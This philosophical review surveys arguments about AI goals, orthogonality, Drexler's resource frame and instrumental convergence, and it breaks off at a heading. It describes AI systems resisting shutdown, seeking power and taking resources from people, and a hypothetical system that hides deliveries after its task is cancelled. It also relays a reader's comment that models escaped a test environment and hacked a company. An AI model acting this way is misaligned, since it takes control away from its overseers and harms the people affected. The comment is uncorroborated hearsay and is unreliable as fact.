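In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the human case provides no evidence of how far trained AI will diverge from what it was selected for. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe.) Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and its built-in rewards. Each person then learns from scratch. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes a single step. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that produce the network's behaviour.

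On this view, a modern person who loves ice cream is a new learner who came to like it because eating it was rewarding, not an ancestral human in new surroundings. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are different training runs, so comparing them can't show how one trained system will behave when its conditions change.

The contraceptive pill is a partial counterexample. Many women who were already adults when it went on sale in 1960 began to use it, so the same individuals did change their behaviour in new conditions in a way that reduced their fitness. But Pope could answer that nothing in their own lives had trained them to maximize descendants. They went on seeking what had always been rewarding to them. The example shows that what people want can differ from what their genome was selected for, but it doesn't show that it differs from what their own lives trained them to want.

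Pope also thinks that AI developers have advantages that evolution lacked. According to a reader's summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope argues that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't reward them for pursuing it, whereas AI systems learn about human values from their training data. Developers can also penalise bad behaviour when they see it, but evolution couldn't discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. The ability to penalise behaviour is a real advantage, though it covers only behaviour that developers can recognise. The AI's knowledge of human values is a weaker advantage, because a system can understand a value without sharing it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), where they note that a system can predict what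 drunk people will say without being drunk.

Pope compares evolution to an imaginary car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. The only lesson for other car makers is not to use landmines. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this reasoning would rule out almost every argument from similar cases, because we usually understand the mechanism in the earlier case and it rarely carries over exactly. A defender of Pope replied in the comments that the example was meant to show two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes.

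The causes are partly the same in humans and AI. Pope is right that a brain's learning process comes between the genome and a person's goals, and that nothing quite like it comes between gradient descent and a network, so humans are a poor guide to how large the gap will be in AI. But the first two steps of the argument don't depend on that extra layer, because a process that scores behaviour can favour either of two motives that produce the same behaviour, whether it acts on genes or on parameters.

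Yudkowsky and Soares agree that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but they think the difference makes an AI less likely to become genuinely friendly. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to specify a whole brain. Our ancestors did better if other people thought they were friendly, and genes for genuine friendliness were a simple way to achieve that. A network with billions or trillions of parameters has room for a huge number of separate habits that look friendly, so gradient descent depends less on the simple solution.

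This is a reasonable conjecture about one difference, but the same large number of parameters also lets developers correct a network in much finer detail than selection can correct a species. It isn't clear which effect is larger. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope recommends studying how people form values during their lives, because this happens all around us and researchers can experiment on it.

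*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like animal breeding than natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can look at each litter, notice problems and change the test. Natural selection involves no such foresight. But the breeder still selects by behaviour. One dog may be calm because it likes people and another because it fears the breeder, and both will pass until someone tests them with the breeder out of the room.

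How much this difference matters for AI depends on whether developers test systems in conditions where the possible motives would lead to different behavior. Researchers can study this directly by training many networks in a setting where two motives lead to the same behavior and then changing the setting. Nobody can do the same with human evolution, which happened only once.

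## Can high intelligence go with any motive, or with none?

Training can give an AI system motives that its developers didn't intend. This would be less worrying if any sufficiently intelligent system noticed that its goals were bad and changed them, as people sometimes do, or if a system could be highly intelligent without lasting motives. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but the thesis leaves open whether an intelligent system needs goals of its own.

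### Possible, practical or likely

Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He calls the two "orthogonal axes", meaning that an agent's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. An agent could therefore be far better than any person at all of these and use its whole ability to count grains of sand.

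The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated set of goals. An agent that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

People often read more into the thesis than this, so it helps to separate three claims.

| Reading | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
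| Possible | A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal | A proof that great skill at planning rules out many goals |
| Practical | Developers could build such an agent with almost any goal they chose | Repeated failures to give capable systems the intended goals |
| Likely | Highly intelligent systems will often end up with strange or harmful goals | Evidence that the usual training methods tend to produce good ones |

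Bostrom's thesis is only a claim about what is possible. He adds in a footnote that it might still be hard to give a particular goal, or one that respects people, to a superintelligent agent, meaning an agent far more capable than any human. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also takes the thesis to mean only that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or any other particular thing. How often such systems would fail to care is a separate question.

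Reinforcement learning provides some evidence for the practical reading. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), notes that developers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward that isn't too rare to learn from. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing properly. Dung takes the reward to determine the system's final goal, using "goal" only to describe patterns of behaviour. However, several motives can earn the same reward during training. The circling player therefore shows that skill can serve a pointless score, but not that developers can choose what a system wants. Dung leaves open whether many different rewards could produce the broad competence that the real world requires.

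### Would an intelligent agent do what it ought to?

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't have bad goals, because it would form true beliefs about what is worth doing and those beliefs would move it to act. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives a reason to doubt this. He thought that beliefs never move anyone without the help of a desire. If that is true of moral beliefs, an agent could know that it ought to keep a promise and break it anyway, because it doesn't care about doing what it ought to do.

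*General purpose intelligence* describes orthogonality as related to Hume's view but narrower, because it concerns how efficiently an agent solves problems rather than reason and morality in general. It could therefore be true even if Hume was wrong. Bostrom gives three ways this could happen. An agent might have a standing desire so strong that it overrides whatever its beliefs move it to do. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

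Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, so he can accept Parfit's view that the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are objective, there is "a decent chance, and not certainty" that AI systems will discover and adopt them, because any rational agent, biological or digital, might recognise moral laws as binding. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue from people's ability to reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth a lifetime and take up something else. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, but doubt it for human-like general intelligence, which can also examine the goal. They think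 people who warn about superintelligent AI assume general intelligence when claiming that AI will escape human control, but instrumental intelligence when claiming that it could have any goal.

Dung replies that being able to examine a goal is different from having a reason to change it. A superintelligent agent that wanted only paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound moral advice. But replacing its goal with a better one would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so by its own standards the change would usually be a mistake.

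People do revise some of their final goals, such as winning at chess or pleasing a parent. Dung suggests that the proper comparison may be with basic drives, since nobody decides to give up breathing, but this seems to overlook these other goals. A better explanation of why people change their goals may be that they have many motives and can judge one by the others. The sand-counter may also want friends, or want to be someone who does some good. An agent with a single final goal has no other motive to judge it by. On this account, reflection can improve an agent's goals, but the result depends on the motives the agent starts with.

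Someone who thinks reason can motivate by itself will reject that account. Dung sets out an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström that reason would guarantee good behaviour only if there were objective moral truths, a superintelligent agent could know them, and moral internalism were correct. In its strong form, internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

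These views are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% did the same for internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks the real share is probably smaller, because believers in objective moral truth are more likely than others to reject internalism.

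Even the strong form of internalism may not help, because it would affect how we should describe a dangerous machine without changing what the machine does. Internalists know that someone can teach moral philosophy brilliantly and feel no urge to behave well, but they say that such a person isn't making sincere moral judgements or doesn't fully grasp the moral words. Dung points out that they would say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

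A defender of moral reason could answer that the professor and the machine both fail to understand something that an agent with superior understanding in every field would grasp. This is probably the best reply available, but it concerns understanding in a richer sense, while the thesis concerns skill at reaching goals. Dung argues that to refute the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals.

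Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that working intelligence needs many values. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to check, and ordinary life offers many more options than chess. An agent therefore needs something that makes a few options stand out. In animals, values do this. Fear, for example, draws attention to the sound of a cracking twig. Heylighen concludes that an agent with one rigid goal could not narrow down the possibilities.

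But an agent can pick out what is relevant without having another final goal. Chess programs, for example, narrow their search by estimating how good a position is, and those estimates serve only the goal of winning. The simulated bird that found more worms when it also liked novelty gives Heylighen some support, because it suggests that an agent with limited abilities may need extra motives to do well. However, neither a liking for novelty nor a fear of cracking twigs would make an agent care about anyone else.

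Dung discusses Peter Railton's proposal that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. His proposal bears on how likely bad goals are in an intelligent agent, since he doesn't claim that intelligence without morality is impossible. If he is right, a broadly capable system trained in something like the way humans learn should also develop some moral sensitivity.

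### Drexler's resource frame

In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether an intelligent system will have a final goal at all, whereas much of this debate is about which one it will have. He thinks that people see AI through a "creature frame", expecting intelligence to come with self-preservation, goals of its own and resistance to constraints, because every intelligent being they have met evolved biologically. He prefers a "resource frame", which treats intelligence as a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct. His main evidence is a list of features that organisms can't do without but AI systems can.

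| Feature | Why organisms need it | Why it is optional for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Species persist through it | People can build and copy systems |
| Self-modification | Organisms grow, heal and learn | Developers can update a system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | Users can start a system when they need it |
| Acting on the world | An organism has to act to survive | A system can persist without acting, and respond without initiating |
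| Goals as an organising principle | Every ability has to serve fitness | A system can learn patterns of goal-directed behaviour without goals of its own |

Drexler attributes the difference to what evolution and training select for. Evolution removes animals that fail to keep themselves alive, but training doesn't score a system on its own survival. He thinks training usually produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role. For instance, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

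Useful kinds of continuity don't require a lasting self either. Copies of a system can share what they learn through common updates, so the knowledge outlasts any particular copy. For large projects, Drexler suggests the division of labour that human organisations already use. Some AI systems would draw up plans, people would choose between those plans, other systems would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others would check the results.

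Bostrom and others argue that advanced AI agents with almost any final goal would try to protect themselves and gather resources. Drexler accepts the argument but points out that it applies to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that merely reason about them. For example, a model can explain how a company might crush its competitors without trying to do so itself.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, partly because they learn such behaviour from human writing. He also accepts that someone could deliberately build a system with drives, and he doesn't claim that AI is safe. He argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs don't.

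This is a good argument against the claim that capable but controllable AI is impossible. It is less reassuring about what will happen, because developers have to choose the controllable designs, and a single bad choice could do great harm.

### Two senses of "goal"

The philosopher Maarten Boudry reaches similar conclusions from biology in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He argues that the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures and the programmed goals of digital systems, which are very different. The drives are non-negotiable, hold in every context, and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive. Programmed goals are narrow and depend on context, with no self behind them. He writes that a chatbot will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

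Boudry thinks that a real interest requires a history of reproduction and competition. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but genes for better markings leave more copies of themselves, so something is at stake for those genes. Nothing comparable depends on whether a deployed language model deceives a user, so he regards what the model does as only the appearance of deception. He accepts that AI systems could acquire their own drives if they reproduced and competed in the wild for millions of rounds.

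The distinction is a useful warning against assuming that an AI system resembles an animal, but it leaves out the unintended aims that can arise in training, which are neither evolved nor programmed. Boudry also makes evolved goals sound more rigid than they are, since a hungry mouse that finds no food will turn to mating. His account of interests is based on the past, but we need to predict what a model will do next, because a false answer that loses a user money does the same harm whether or not the model had an interest in deceiving them.

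### Does finishing a long task amount to wanting something?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a different definition of wanting matters for safety. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online material for their book, they say an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as things change. This is the predictive reading of a motive, and they make no claim about feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reply to the book, accepts that an AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

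Soares had defended this reasoning in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Suppose a museum director asks an AI system to get an exhibition open in six months. A lender withdraws a painting, customs officers hold up a shipment and the caterer goes bankrupt. Nobody could write instructions in advance for everything that might go wrong, so the system has to understand each problem, find a way round it and return to the same goal. If it switched to a new goal after every setback, the exhibition would never open.

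Soares calls this persistence wanting "in the behaviorist sense". We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but he thinks we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares concludes that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same thing. When he wrote this, AI systems were poor at long tasks and didn't seem to want much. They have since become much better at such tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which showed exponential growth in the length of task these systems can complete. If he is right, they should also have come to behave more as if they want things.

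A machine could then be dangerous even without human drives. In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee. It will avoid the traffic without any survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee if a truck smashes it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes from this behavior, even if a machine avoids destruction for a different reason than the fear that leads animals to avoid death. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* in effect recommends using Dennett's intentional stance to predict what such a machine will do.

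*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* gives reasons to doubt that developers will settle for passive systems. It reports that some AI systems did act a bit lazy, and that the companies retrained them to push harder. Finding a new medical treatment takes more initiative than answering a question, so developers who want treatments have a reason to train for initiative.

### What remains in dispute

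Drexler could accept most of this. Both sides think that AI need not have human drives and that it can pursue a target within a task. They disagree about where the target comes from, whether it outlasts the task, and who can change it.

Suppose the museum director cancels the exhibition after four months. A system that wants to carry out the director's current instructions will cancel the deliveries. A system that wants the exhibition to open has a reason to let the deliveries go ahead, and perhaps not to mention them. Before the cancellation, both may have dealt with the lender, the customs officers and the caterer in the same way. Success at a long task therefore shows that a system keeps pursuing a goal, but not which of these two goals it is pursuing.

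Soares expects a system's real target to be a complicated mix of things that correlated with success in training, as human motives correlated with fitness. An attempt to shut the system down would then be another obstacle to reaching that target. His expectation is a claim about what training produces, and it doesn't follow from his definition of wanting. Responsive agency is a competing claim about what training produces.

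One reader's review of Soares's post lists three ways skill at long tasks might not lead to disaster. The system might also want to be honest and helpful, strongly enough to outweigh its other aims when they conflict. Its motivation might work in a way that doesn't make turning against people attractive, even in new situations. Or people might decide not to build systems that pursue long tasks without supervision. Persistence need not make someone hard to stop, since a good builder will go to great lengths to find a missing part but still stop work when the client cancels. A main disagreement between the two sides is whether training can reliably produce that combination in AI.

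It can also be unclear whether a motive belongs to a whole system or to its parts. By Soares's definition, a firm that spends fifteen years building a tunnel wants the tunnel, even if none of its original staff stays to the end. Drexler and Boudry both stress that an AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then disappear. No single model has to care about the final result, but the whole system could still pursue it persistently. In Drexler's design, people choose the plan, so they can also abandon it. If they step back to save time, the design loses much of its protection even though the models haven't changed.

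In a comment under Boudry's essay, a reader describes OpenAI models that recently broke out of an isolated test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and kept moving control of the operation between public services over a weekend, without human help. Such persistence would clearly count as wanting in Soares's sense, but it would not show that the models had a standing drive before they received the task. Boudry's picture of a chatbot waiting for a question could still be accurate until someone asks one.

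Observing a system when its task is going well can't answer these questions. Researchers could learn more by cancelling the task, replacing it with an opposite one, or leaving the system running with nothing to do. A responsive system should stop in the first case, switch in the second, and wait in the third.

### Building a drive on purpose

AI may not need standing drives, but at least one researcher wants to add them. Present-day agents depend on surrounding software, called a harness, that sets the objective and controls when the agent retries or stops. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes moving some of this control into the agent. An "id" would determine whether to continue, stop or change course, and a language model, the "ego", would work out how. Shkolnikov borrows these terms from psychoanalysis only to label this division of labour.

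Shkolnikov's experiment, published in September 2026, tests whether something like a drive can arise without general reasoning. A simulated body moves around a virtual Petri dish that contains food. A weak built-in command pushes the body towards a rough estimate of the food's position, and a controller with only twenty parameters adds its own push. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near the food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the same body. No controller receives a reward or any information about its remaining lifetime. Controllers that stay near food last longer, so they have more chances to leave copies.

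When the rough estimate was good enough to bring the body close to the food, selection produced controllers that pushed backward almost constantly instead of steering by their senses. This kept the body just inside the feeding area. Shkolnikov had expected steering, and a hand-written steering controller did better, but the backward push was easier for selection to find.

Shkolnikov then let the estimate go out of date, so that a constant push no longer worked well. In further tests, halfway through the run, either the food sensor swapped left and right or the food moved to a different source. The table shows how much time the body spent near the food in each of three runs.

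| Situation | Populations that kept adapting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate out of date | 68%, 74% and 86% | 41% for the best constant push; 67% for a hand-written controller |
| Sensor reversed | Above 41% in all three | Below 1% for populations that had stopped adapting |
| Food moved to another source | 80%, 54% and 72% | 43%, 17% and 20% for populations that had stopped adapting |

The controllers came to use information about food without anyone telling them to seek it, and the population changed its behaviour when that information became misleading. But Shkolnikov decided that food would prolong their lives, so selection still had a criterion, even though no controller received it as a goal. The backward push is another case where selecting for one result produced behaviour the designer hadn't intended.

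The learning also took place in the population rather than in individual controllers, and nothing in the results suggests that any controller tried to survive. Each condition had 2,048 lineages, but the lineages in a run shared the same world and starting conditions, so Shkolnikov counts only three independent results per condition. The body in the dish had only one kind of need, which depended entirely on its location.

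The experiment adds little on the orthogonality thesis, because bacteria already show that useful steering doesn't require much intelligence. It bears more directly on Drexler's claim about defaults. Shkolnikov proposes deliberately giving an AI agent a drive that lasts from one task to the next, a feature that Drexler says AI can do without. Shkolnikov warns that unwanted behaviour could then last just as long. The experiment didn't connect the controller to a language model, so nobody yet knows what such an agent would do if its drive conflicted with its user's request.

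## Do agents with different final goals adopt the same intermediate goals?

Shkolnikov wants to build a drive into AI agents, but some researchers think advanced agents will behave as if they had drives anyway. An agent that wants to count sand, prove a theorem or win at chess will usually do better if it stays in working order and has plenty of computing power. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will therefore adopt many of the same instrumental goals. If that is right, we can predict some of an AI system's instrumental goals without knowing its final goal.

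### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's list

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used "drive" for a tendency that advanced AI systems will have unless it is explicitly counteracted. His main example is a robot that values only winning at chess. It can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, even without a fear of death. The same is true of the coffee-fetching robot in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. The chess robot also has a reason to rob a bank, because money would pay for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

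Omohundro also expects advanced systems to improve themselves until they are almost perfectly rational. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles for ever, spending money on every leg. An agent that could inspect its own design would want to remove flaws like this before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, has little to gain from making all its beliefs consistent, and that doing so might take more resources than it saves.

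Bostrom lists five instrumental goals. Each resembles a human motive, but people often keep a motive after it stops being useful. An agent that wants something only as a means has no reason to pursue it once it no longer helps.

| Instrumental goal | Human motive it resembles | When the agent has no reason to pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Fear of death | Someone else will do the job as well |
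| Keeping its final goals | Loyalty to one's values | Changing a goal would serve it better, for instance by winning the trust of partners who can inspect it |
| Better thinking | Curiosity | Good advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | Pleasure in new tools | The tool would cost more than it saved |
| Resources | Greed; the wish for comfort or status | Getting more would cost more than it added |

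Bostrom uses the sea squirt to illustrate how thinking can stop being useful. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Survival can also become less important. An agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy, so Bostrom suggests that it would care more about keeping its goals than about keeping any particular body. Omohundro thinks the copies would still protect themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

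A modest goal limits an agent's demand for resources only if gathering or using them conflicts with something else the agent cares about. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9% sure that it counted correctly, and that each further check would remove nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check would add 0.09 percentage points of confidence, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. With no other use for its time, the agent would keep checking forever and keep gathering resources to check with. If it also cared slightly about saving electricity, and valued the electricity used in each check as much as 0.005 percentage points of confidence, it would stop after two checks.

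### Freestone's reversal

In *There is only one goal or drive*, Freestone argues that this account has the order backwards and that self-perpetuation is the only thing that deserves to be called a goal. Bacteria that live inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid glow only when they are crowded together. The squid feeds them, and their light hides it from predators below. The glow exists because it helps both species persist, and Freestone says the same must be true of anything an AI system does, since a system that fails to keep itself going will disappear before it can do much else. On this view, an AI will keep making paperclips only if doing so helps it survive.

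This is a reasonable account of which things survive a long period of selection, but it doesn't explain what they aim at. A baker has to breathe to bake, but that isn't why they bake. When a reader pointed out that many people want sex without offspring, Freestone answered that humans would start to disappear if enough people behaved this way. That answer is about the future of the population and doesn't explain what those people want.

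We can separate the two accounts by imagining a machine that wants a theorem proved. Its owners offer to scrap it and spend the savings on a team of mathematicians who are more likely to succeed. The machine should accept if survival is only a means to its goal, and refuse if survival is its final goal. Freestone concedes that an AI system might wipe out humanity in pursuit of paperclips and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. That system would have pursued an aim that didn't serve its survival.

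Freestone's essay denies that anything, including a person, has goals in the strict sense, so it may not be confusing how a behaviour originated with what an agent aims at. Its claim is then about which things persist. If AI systems copied themselves and competed for a long time, selection might well favour those that protected themselves, but that is little help in predicting what a newly built system will do.

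### The argument in steps

The case for instrumental convergence doesn't need any competition between AI systems. We can set it out as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends into the future, and chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For most such goals, success is more likely if the agent survives, keeps the goal, and gains knowledge, technology and resources.
3. A capable agent will recognise this.
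4. Getting these things will usually cost the agent less than they are worth to it.
5. Most capable agents with such goals will therefore pursue them.

The first premise excludes many systems. An agent whose goal covers only the next ten minutes would gain nothing from starting a space programme, and Drexler's responsive systems may have no lasting final goal. The argument applies best to an agent with one long-term goal that it can never complete. In stating the thesis, Bostrom moves almost directly from the second premise to the conclusion, and critics have concentrated on the fourth premise.

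Many writers now group the items on Bostrom's list as forms of power. Carlsmith does so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which argues that agents with faulty objectives may try to gain power over people and keep it when people try to stop them. That conclusion also depends on premises about how often objectives are faulty and how capable the agents are.

### Three outcomes against one

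A simple mathematical case has four outcomes, A, B, C and D. One move leads to A, where the agent stays. The other leads to a junction from which it can reach B, C or D. Suppose we know nothing about what the agent wants, so we treat the value it places on each outcome as an independent random draw from the same range, with no ties.

The agent will choose the first move only if A is its favourite outcome. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, so this happens in one quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the agent goes to the junction because it has to pass through it to reach the outcome it wants, such as B, and not because it wants options for their own sake. With *n* outcomes beyond the junction, the agent chooses the second move in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, which is 99% when *n* is 99.

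The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it cared only about where it would be after one step, it would compare A with the junction itself, and with random values it would be equally likely to prefer either.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, without needing to assume independent draws. For example, there are 24 ways to assign any four different values to A, B, C and D. A gets the highest value in six of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. Roughly, they show that if one part of an environment contains a copy of another part and something more, then at least half of the reassignments of any set of rewards will favour the larger part.

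"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a position as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result an agent could achieve from there. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward it finds there. A position from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, and one with three such places has a power of 3/4.

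When a ghost catches the player in the video game Pac-Man, the game ends in a single final state. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues show that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will avoid being caught straight away. Most of those reward functions are unrelated to the game's usual score. If shutdown is likewise a single state that the agent can't leave, the agent will also avoid shutdown under most reward functions.

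Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, so the tendency isn't universal. Their theorems concern agents that choose perfectly, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result about power to agents that choose almost perfectly.

### Taking what it doesn't care about

An agent with no interest in people might still interfere with them to get resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a world divided into regions, where the agent can gain and spend resources in each. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region but can take resources from it without spending more than it gains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy involves acting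 in that region to get them.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent wants 1s. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip another bit. Suppose the agent's region starts as 0 0 0, and a region where people live starts as 1 0 1. The agent values each 1 in its own region at one. The table shows what the agent does for different values of a 1 in the people's region, with X for a burnt bit.

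| Value of a 1 in the people's region | People's region at the end | Agent's region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Less than ½ | X X X | 1 1 1 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1 X 1 | X 1 1 |
| More than 1 | 1 1 1 | X X 1 |

The more the agent cares about the people's region, the more of it the agent protects, but it never leaves the middle bit at 0, even if the people like it that way. The agent either uses their region for fuel or rearranges it to suit its own values.

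Some writers have argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would become ethical. Waser, for instance, thought that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade, but only while trading brings in more than taking by force. The benefits of trade therefore give weaker parties little protection against an agent that no longer needs their consent.

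The conclusion is easy to reach in this model because the agent knows the best strategy and the theorems apply only where taking resources yields at least as much as it uses up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that real systems will rely on approximations, and that the model treats the agent as separate from the world, which makes it awkward for studying self-preservation. They also mention that nobody has to build an agent that maximises anything.

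### Useful to have, but worth getting?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom conflates the claim that something would help an agent with the claim that the agent should pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but it doesn't follow that he should try to become one, since trying would take time he values more than the money and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

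We can add a cost to the example with four outcomes. Let the values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let going to the junction cost the agent *c*. The share of agents that go there is then

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

This is 65% with a cost of 0.1, almost exactly 50% with a cost of 0.25, and 27% with a cost of 0.5. Keeping three outcomes open is therefore a real advantage, but a fairly small cost can cancel it.

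People sometimes reply that everything would have only minor downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides minor assumes something about its desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. This answer is fair for downsides such as the agent's dislike of an activity. It is less convincing for time and energy, because a more skilful agent would need less of both to get the same resources.

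Gallow then asks what an agent with random desires would do. For any one-off choice between two actions, he proves that such an agent is as likely to prefer either. This may seem to contradict the three-quarters result, but the junction offers a further choice. If the second move led to B, C or D at random, the agent would go there only half the time. When there are later choices, or more than two actions, Gallow finds three biases:

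- The agent somewhat favours actions that leave less to chance. In the example, suppose B, C and D were each a gamble among a great many outcomes. Each would then be worth close to the average, and the agent would be about as likely to prefer A as the junction.
- It favours actions that allow more choices later, as in the original example.
- It often favours keeping its desires. Suppose that with its present desires it could choose either of two prizes, but with new ones it would certainly take the first. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes against a single third one, so it will do so about two times in three, even if it also has feelings about the change itself.

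In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow finds that agents with random desires have no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources. Such an agent may even prefer Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, since each round it survives brings another choice. He adds that an outcome can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

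The roulette case also shows how strange random desires are, since they include separate, unrelated attitudes to surviving exactly three rounds and exactly four. An agent that wants a theorem proved values every future that contains the proof, and has a clear reason to take the safe option if it can then carry on working. This assumes something about the agent's goal, as Gallow could point out. His results show that the thesis can't rest only on our ignorance of an agent's goals, and needs a claim about the kind of goals that AI systems will have, such as goals about lasting results in the world.

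In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) questions a different part of the argument. Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that survival and resources "promote" an agent's goals, and philosophers disagree about what promoting a goal involves. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusions. An account based on probability must at least specify what an action is being compared with. For example, buying computers may make a proof more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than spending the same months working on the proof.

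*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) stresses that agents have many goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. It argues that anyone who claims AI systems would disempower humanity has to show that the systems would care too little about the consequences to be deterred from seeking power. That requirement is slightly too strong. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent that cares about people will still strip their region of resources if the gain elsewhere outweighs its concern for them. An agent that adds up weighted motives can therefore care about people to some extent and still harm them when enough is at stake, whereas one that strictly ranks not harming people above its other goals won't harm them for any gain elsewhere.

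### Can we rank options by power?

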